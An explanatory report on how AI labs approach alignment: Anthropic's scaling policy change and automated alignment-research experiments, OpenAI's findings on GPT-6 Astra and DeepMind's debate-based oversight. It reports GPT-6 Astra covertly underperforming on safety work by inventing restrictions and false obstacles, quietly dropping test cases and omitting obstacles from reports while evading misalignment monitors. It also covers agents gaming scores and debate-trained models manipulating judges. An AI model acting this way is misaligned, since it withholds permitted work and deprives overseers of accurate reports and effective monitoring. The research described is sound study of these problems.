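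A commenter on Bowman's checklist asked what Anthropic should do if it had enough compute for a big training run or an expensive safety project, but not both. The commenter thought staying near the frontier was probably right in general, but was much less sure in that case, and suggested that Anthropic decide in advance when it would stop prioritizing the frontier. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such rule to appeal to when it competed for compute and lost.

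In an essay of November 30, 2026, which Ortutay quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to calls for a halt to AI development. He wrote that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He still wanted the industry to slow down, and announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks.

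The point about authoritarian states gives democracies a reason to stay ahead of them, but it does not show that Anthropic has to keep up with other American companies. The case for keeping up is that if Anthropic fell behind, its rivals might continue with less care, and there would be less safety research on frontier models. This is plausible, and other companies may well adopt methods that Anthropic develops. But nobody knows how much faster AI is advancing because Anthropic is competing, so it is hard to say whether the extra research makes up for the time lost.

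Amodei's main answer to the race is regulation that binds everyone. Ortutay reports that, among other measures, Amodei wants rules that stop companies from training or releasing models above set capability levels unless their safety and security have improved to match.

### The end of the unilateral pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a self-imposed rule like this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The October 2024 revision kept this commitment and added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development.

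The pledge could give alignment researchers more time, because it required the company to wait if safeguards fell behind capabilities. It did not provide them with any compute.

Anthropic gave up the unilateral pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective February 24, 2026. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. The remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

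| Situation if Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate | Earlier policy, as Anthropic now describes it | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | Pause | Delay until the safeguards are adequate or the lead is gone |
| Every relevant competitor has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

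A race is most likely to produce the last of these situations. Anthropic argues that a pause would do little good in that case, because the risk to society depends on all developers. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

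Version 3.0 replaces the pledge with a greater reliance on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its public mission, must approve the report. Outside reviewers must examine any report that covers highly capable models and omits significant information from the public version.

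In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to change as it learned more. But people who relied on the pledge most needed Anthropic to keep it when doing so would be difficult.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, defends the change. The post says one of the original goals was to make developers work urgently on reducing risks. Anthropic hopes to keep this pressure through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which it will grade itself. It credits the earlier RSP with helping it build its current protections against misuse and theft of its models. However,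 that policy forbade Anthropic to go ahead without adequate safeguards, whereas missing a Roadmap goal is embarrassing but does not stop a training run.

The old policy might also soon have required more of Anthropic. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. If a model had crossed the threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models. The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid this requirement, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

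Version 3.0 contains a warning that applies to Anthropic's own plan. Once AI can automate research, AI systems may produce much of the evidence about whether AI is safe. Anthropic recommends that developers then use very high standards of evidence and seriously consider that their AI systems may have manipulated that evidence.

### Goals, dates and compute

Anthropic does not promise a share of its compute to alignment research or set a date for an automated alignment researcher in *Core views*, the Roadmap or version 3.0 of the RSP. The RSP comes closest to promising compute by making one executive responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy, but it doesn't specify how much is sufficient.

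Anthropic has also set dates for automating other safety work. *Previous goals*, an archive of the Roadmap, describes a plan to build, by January 2027, a method that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons better than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported finishing early, with an automated system that matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It also aims to automate investigations of some cyberattacks by January 2027. Both projects address misuse of models by people rather than whether the models are aligned.

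The Roadmap's only alignment goal was due on October 1, 2026. It called for Anthropic to check its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and to test its alignment assessments on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. It had done much of the work but had tested its arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely reviewing samples of training data, because the reviews found nothing that other checks had missed. By late November, Anthropic had not published a replacement and was still considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

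In the same Roadmap, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it lists AI among the fields this might affect. Anthropic has not published a goal for how much of that labor should go to alignment. It can still move resources when its leaders choose to. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects in November 2026.

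The researcher Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Anthropic may be giving alignment a larger share of its compute than OpenAI ever did, but it has not promised a figure. This avoids a pledge it might break, but it also leaves Leike's new team, unlike his old one, without a public pledge to cite if it runs short of compute.

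## Tests of AI systems as alignment researchers

The case for automating alignment research starts with the claim that AI systems can do it at all. Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 that test this claim. In both, copies of Claude proposed methods, trained models and decided what to try next, while people chose the problem and how to score it. The agents did very well, but Anthropic had picked problems where success could be measured with a number, and much of alignment research has no such measure.

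### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

In the first experiment, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from OpenAI's Superalignment team: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can label its examples. Two of the five authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked on the problem at OpenAI.

The supervisor was an open model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. Because both models were small, each training run took less than two hours.

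Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment and sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR, the share of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student had closed. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code. The researchers suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point to each agent, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight, and gave no further guidance.

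For comparison, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for about 800 hours in total, and computing and use of Claude cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. The original post and Anthropic's April summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), both give these figures.

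The comparison is not quite even, because the two researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The researchers also worked only about 112 hours in total, assuming eight-hour days. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later experiment, their time would have cost about $17,000. The agents were therefore not much cheaper overall, but they got a far better result in about the same number of days.

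Without the vague starting points, the agents converged on a few approaches and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed instructions made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed order of work, from proposal to plan to code, agents tended to start a full training run before checking whether the idea was sound, whereas agents left to choose their own order ran small tests first.

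### Trying the methods elsewhere

The agents could submit predictions without limit and saw a score each time, so the test data guided their search as well as measuring its result. A method found this way may work on one dataset and fail on others. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the methods to judging math answers and judging code, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code. It relied on the guesses the strong model would make without any training, which were much less accurate for code.

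The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the original post it had reached a PGR of 0.78. The failure is therefore not direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97, which neither account reports testing in production.

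The original post does explain what went wrong. The method asks the strong model, before any training, which answer it prefers, using several wordings and both orders. It also estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on examples of each kind, then combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor picks answer B on a kind of example where it is right 60 percent of the time, while the strong model gives answer A a 70 percent chance of being better. The probability that A is better is then:

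(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The new label favors A, reversing the supervisor's choice of B. If the strong model had given A only a 52 percent chance, the result would have been 0.42, and the label would still favor B. On Anthropic's production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully. Wen and colleagues suspect that they could have obtained clearer preferences, for instance by letting the model reason before choosing, but they had not tried this.

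They concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. This is a serious limitation because alignment methods eventually have to work on models that nobody has built yet.

The experiment also produced some evidence that checking research is easier than doing it. Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. They do not expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results, since nothing would then keep the methods understandable. One remedy they suggest is to train agents to produce work people can follow. Kirchner's earlier study at OpenAI tried to do this with school mathematics.

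### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, published in August, used problems closer to a company's everyday alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, one at a time, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behavior, they chose a model with plenty of room to improve.

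Four other Claude agents began by surveying the published research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising, and each repeated the same steps:

1. The agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, and picked a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before it saw any result, so that it could not adjust the explanation afterwards.
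3. Monitoring models read the code. They rejected methods that copied answers from a more capable model or used test data, and methods whose code did not match the paper.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

Each behavior had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

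share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 has closed 0.8 of the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Closing 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 of the three gaps gives a score of 0.54. If the third share is 0, the score is 0 (the ordinary average would be 0.43), so an agent gained nothing by improving only two of the benchmarks. Using several benchmarks seems to have been necessary, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize.

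The shares below are for the winning methods on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. They come from the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026).

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows is false when under pressure | 82% | 163 |
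| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 170 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly for a needless advantage | 41% | 162 |
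| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 221 |

One more benchmark for each behavior, hidden from the agents, tested the same weakness in a different setting. The one for prompt injection, for example, had the model use software tools. The agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors.

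The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so less biased evidence comes from Petri, a tool that runs automated audits like those Leike described. The chosen methods improved the audit scores for almost every behavior and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate week-long run, agents reduced all ten behaviors at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Even these models are probably much smaller than the ones Anthropic sells, and the main results all come from small models.

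### What the capability check missed

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so each method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, grade-school math and following instructions. The program rejected a method only if a score fell by more than chance could explain, which meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points with 200 or 300 questions in each test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

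Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The math score fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking. Any one of these drops could be noise, but the decline in instruction following is probably real, because all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times if the runs were independent and each score were equally likely to rise or fall. A 10-point loss in instruction following would matter to paying customers. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

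The paper's first abstract made much the same claim, but the later one says "largely preserving". Chen and colleagues also removed "Reliably" from the title and added "Well-characterized". They first wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, then changed this to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". The new wording is more accurate, since fallible people choose the benchmarks and AI models grade many of the answers.

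In both experiments, agents sometimes tried to game the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they detected.

### The comparison with human researchers

For the August study, Anthropic also paid 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so. But on three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours.

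Anthropic illustrates the result with a chart for deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. The first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all the ideas from six researchers. On the same page, Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human one, a much smaller difference. Most of the difference in the chart comes from comparing the winners of long searches with typical single attempts.

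Machine learning researchers usually revise their ideas after seeing how they score. The researchers in this test could not, whereas the agents could do so about 150 times for each failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy results also makes that result look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and noise typically moved each score by 3 points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

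Each agent used about $4 worth of Claude an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the cost of the chips for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. At these prices, Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called proposing research directions the only meaningful human role in the first experiment (Clark 2026, in *Import AI 454*). He thought the main question was when machines could do this well themselves. The August study tested a limited version of that question. The agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets of runs did about equally well.

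The result suggests that once people have defined a problem, their hints no longer help much. It is weaker evidence that agents could set a research agenda, because people had already decided which failures to study and how to measure them, and the agents had all read the same literature, most of it written by people.

The agents also stayed close to that literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published idea, which was to train the model on those of its own answers that did not flatter the user. When the researchers accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the agents' ideas scored as much more original than the human ones, and benchmark results did not get worse. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

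### Claude trains a stronger Claude

The plan for automated alignment research eventually requires a model to align a more capable successor. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not change the training method. The score came from Petri audits covering all ten failures.

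In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8, and is impressive for using only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than its student, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index to the student's 158. The difference in capability between a human-level researcher and a superintelligence would be far larger.

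Anthropic describes the result as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but does not explain the calculation. The main text of the paper compares the result only with open models, whose published alignment training used 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Anthropic's full procedure presumably has to teach a model much more than how to avoid ten failures. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the same kind of audit that was used for the final comparison, so similar scores do not mean that the two versions of Opus 4.8 were equally well aligned.

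Chen and colleagues say that the finding does not apply to alignment as a whole. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training Hubinger expects to produce the most dangerous misalignment.

### Problems that nobody can score

The August paper gives a safety reason for its choice of problems, citing the argument Bowkis and colleagues made in May that automating research is dangerous where flawed human judgment lets errors through. Most of the May paper explains how this could happen even if every AI involved is honestly trying to help.

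In their account, automated alignment research is supposed to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to secretly pursue its own goals. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the model, and it helps assess its successor. A wrong but convincing assessment could therefore lead developers to use a misaligned model to help assess the next one.

Developers can't measure alignment directly, because they would have to put a model where it could do serious harm and see whether it did. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean. In Anthropic's experiments, improvements on the August benchmarks carried over to hidden tests, audits and larger models, which is encouraging, although those are proxies too. But Anthropic also found that a method that worked well on small models did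 almost nothing for Sonnet 4. The researchers could tell because they could score Sonnet 4's answers, and they might never have found out with a model whose answers people could not judge.

People are often bad at this kind of judgment. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light traveled through an invisible medium called the ether. Bowkis and colleagues expect research errors made by AI to be harder to catch than those made by people, partly because training on people's approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Models may also make mistakes no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. There will be far more work to review, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that nobody can follow.

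The evidence for this premise is mixed so far. Bowkis and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples, but they concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The researchers who ran the first Anthropic experiment had little trouble understanding what their agents had done. But by August the agents had produced 1,601 methods, more than people could check by rerunning them, and Claude models did much of the reviewing.

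A safety assessment also has to combine many pieces of evidence, and they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is scheming. They give it ten tests. A scheming model would pass each test half the time, and an honest model would always pass. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02 percent. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass every one. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 2.5 percent, roughly a hundred times higher, even though every test result was reported correctly.

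Bowkis and colleagues think AI will make this problem worse, because copies of a model have the same training and weaknesses. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, invented the audit scenarios and judged the outcomes. The researchers' rules and the benchmarks with fixed answers gave some protection, but a weakness shared by Claude models could have affected several of the checks at once.

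Scientists usually recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them. The paper argues that alignment researchers can't safely rely on this, since an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This argument seems too strong for present systems, because developers do respond to failures that cause limited damage. OpenAI, for example, moved people to safety work and sped up that shift after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The argument is much stronger when a single failure could be irreversible.

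Together, these premises imply that a safety assessment could be misleading without any sabotage. They do not show how likely this is, or that people working without AI would do better. Human alignment researchers also share assumptions and rely on the same proxies. If more capable AI is coming anyway, the alternative to flawed automated research may be too little research. Bowkis and colleagues want agents to be able to do hard-to-check work reliably before anyone depends on that work, but they do not ask companies to abandon the plan.

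Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Anthropic's researchers mainly about how hard it will be to train agents on tasks nobody can score. Anthropic suggests that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use those methods for this training. Bowkis and colleagues reply that someone would have to evaluate the agents' work on the hard tasks to know whether the training had carried over, which is the original problem. The alternative is a theory of generalization good enough to predict whether it would carry over, and Pachocki says OpenAI has no satisfactory one.

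Scalable oversight might help by dividing a difficult judgment into easier ones. But Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods do not explain how to combine the answers when those answers are uncertain and related to one another. They propose several experiments that could start now. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In another, agents continue real projects whose results are too recent to be in their training data, so that researchers can compare the agents' judgment with the actual results.

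Bowkis and colleagues think capabilities research involves fewer hard-to-check tasks than alignment research does. Nothing in Anthropic's August loop is specific to safety, so a company could replace the safety benchmarks with coding tests and have the same agents make a model more capable. Clark similarly concluded from the first experiment that machines would steadily find ways to improve their own performance on more and more tasks.

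### GPT-6 Astra does less on safety tasks

A model may do less for alignment than it could, even on work that can be measured. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported on its Alignment Research Blog that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Mowshowitz noted the finding in his weekly newsletter that month and quoted the report at greater length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 published a fuller account of the tests on November 5, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

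OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem on August 20. On safety and alignment tasks, Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One researcher made no progress for days on a project evaluating sabotage by models, then moved ahead quickly after switching to a different model.

OpenAI tested whether the subject of the work made the difference by building pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16 percent in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rates were almost the same for both versions.

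Open refusals explain only a small part of the gap. OpenAI recalculated it after removing different groups of attempts:

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Those where Astra openly refused | 5 points |
| Also those where its reasoning showed an intention to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those where its reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

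Ethical doubt is clearly associated with the missing work, though this does not prove that it was the cause. The table also shows that a monitor looking only for an explicit decision to do less would leave nearly four-fifths of the gap unexplained. OpenAI says its misalignment monitors did not flag most of the sessions that its researchers had complained about.

OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. When it added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by 50 percent. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that Astra judges the tasks "sketchy" but avoids refusing openly. This is plausible because safety researchers often ask models to do things that look bad out of context, such as helping to train a model that evades monitoring. OpenAI searched many of Astra's reasoning records and found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research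 or hiding its abilities, but could not rule out motives that Astra had not written down.

The gap appeared during reinforcement learning, growing from almost nothing to 6 points. OpenAI found that one of the graders used in that training gave relatively favorable scores to quietly doing less. It also found a set of training examples that made models more likely to invent restrictions and stop work, citing safety. When OpenAI subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model, the gap disappeared. But further tests did not show that either the grader or the examples alone could account for the problem.

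If Astra's shortfall in the test held for all alignment research, a company that gave alignment 20 percent of its AI labor would get only as much work as 12.5 percent would produce in capabilities research. The test does not establish that the shortfall is this general, because it covered coding tasks on which Astra completed little in either version. OpenAI's records of everyday use also show explicit decisions to withhold help in only 0.25 percent of safety tasks, compared with 0.11 percent of capabilities tasks. But those records leave out cases where Astra did less without writing down a decision, and the matched tests suggest that such cases make up most of the problem.

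Covert underperformance could also distort the evidence about whether a model is safe, since an evaluation with missing test cases can make the model look safer than it is. IT之家 reports that Astra sometimes removed test cases from safety evaluations, or narrowed its analysis of how software flaws could be exploited, without clearly telling the user. This is close to what Bowkis and colleagues feared, because such omissions can mislead without any plan to deceive people about the next model, although Astra did conceal what it had left out.

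Scoring an agent's work would not necessarily reveal such a problem, because a benchmark can show that a method works but not how much better it would have been if the agent had tried harder. Anthropic's agents outscored people, so they evidently did a good deal of useful work. But neither experiment tested whether they would have tried harder on an identical capabilities task.

OpenAI says it is developing new evaluations and monitoring for covert underperformance. Its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the company's safety report, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

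## Google DeepMind's reliance on AI-assisted alignment

Google DeepMind set out its safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., April 2025), which compares the plan directly with OpenAI's. The plan also calls for developers to automate alignment research when they can, but as a way to speed up the research rather than as "the primary aim". It gives AI a much larger part in supervising other AI.

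Rohin Shah, the first author, leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group for technical work on existential risk.

### Why the company expects to need AI's help

The plan depends on several assumptions about how AI will develop. One is that progress will be roughly continuous, meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while compute and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test a safety method on one generation of models and correct it before the next. They would not need methods that work on an arbitrarily powerful system.

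Another assumption is that AI may speed up AI research until progress feeds on itself. Shah and colleagues discuss this using a standard model of economic growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A higher β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means extra effort helps more. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort would grow in proportion to software efficiency, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would make growth about 1.4 times as fast, so progress would accelerate. With λ still at 1 and β at 2, each doubling would halve the growth rate. Shah and colleagues found mixed evidence on the real values of λ and β, but considered acceleration plausible enough to plan for.

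Progress can be both continuous and very fast, because continuity, as Shah and colleagues define it, limits how much models improve for a given increase in inputs, not how much they improve in a month. Researchers might have a slightly better model to test every few weeks and too little time to test it. They therefore expected AI to take on more of the safety work, so that people could still notice new problems and react to them. They added that their approach could be "specialized" to produce an AI that does safety research.

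Continuity is least reassuring at the point where a model first becomes able to seize power, since nobody can safely rehearse that. Shah acknowledged some risk there in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, but he still expected to see problems coming. He also thought researchers could already make progress on the underlying ones, such as overseeing superhuman systems. His team usually plans for problems between three months and five years away, according to the transcript in *rohin shah on agi safety*.

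### Two debaters and a weaker judge

The company calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight". The aim is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of an AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect on it. The team prefers to use debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a contract several thousand pages long. A second copy of the model, rewarded for exposing flaws, might point to a clause that lets the other side cancel without notice. The first copy could reply that a later clause rules this out. A human judge would then have to read two clauses instead of the whole contract. If training rewards whichever copy convinces the judge, the first copy should learn that it will lose debates if its contracts contain hidden flaws.

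Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. A dishonest debater may be able to prevent that by breaking a simple question into, say, 100 difficult steps, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which. An opponent who must challenge a single step has only a 1 percent chance of picking the false one. The team's proposed remedy, prover-estimator debate, lets the opponent estimate the probability that each step is true instead. If the opponent gives every step 99 percent, the chance that all 100 are true is only about 37 percent, assuming the steps are independent. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is wrong, but it can't tell because it doesn't know which step is false.

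Shah and colleagues preferred debate to weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of the Superalignment team's largest study, because debate has a mathematical theory behind it. They were less hopeful that researchers could understand models' generalization well enough to rely on it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested whether debate helps a weak judge in practice. The researchers sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets and called the models about 5 million times. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a model of equal or lesser ability picked the winner. The researchers compared debate with letting the judge answer alone, and with "consultancy", in which the judge questions one AI assigned to argue for a particular answer,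 right or wrong.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because half of the consultants argued for wrong answers. Debate compared less favorably with judges answering alone. It helped most judges answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when the debaters were copies of itself.

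The results were more encouraging when an AI chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a company would use it. Judges tended to believe a consultant whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were much better at noticing wrong answers, though they also rejected a few more right ones.

Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw, but the judge did not recognize it.

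### Training models by debate

The 2024 study prompted existing models to debate but did not train them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., August 2026) reports the results of using debate to train a model through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human raters.

They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge:

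1. The model wrote a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, argued that the solution was wrong.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic and 74.7 percent with one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap.

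The two-point gain was small. It was more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, because developers would not have to guess when to stop training, as they would with OpenAI's weak-to-strong students. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell.

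But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge without restrictions like this. However, a subtle error in alignment research may take more than 150 words to explain.

One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the solver lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the normal judge's level, although the solver also resorted to bold type, capital letters and accusations.

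Two outside studies in 2026 help explain when debate works, although neither involved training debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic problems. Debate improved on consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges did much less checking once a critic took part.

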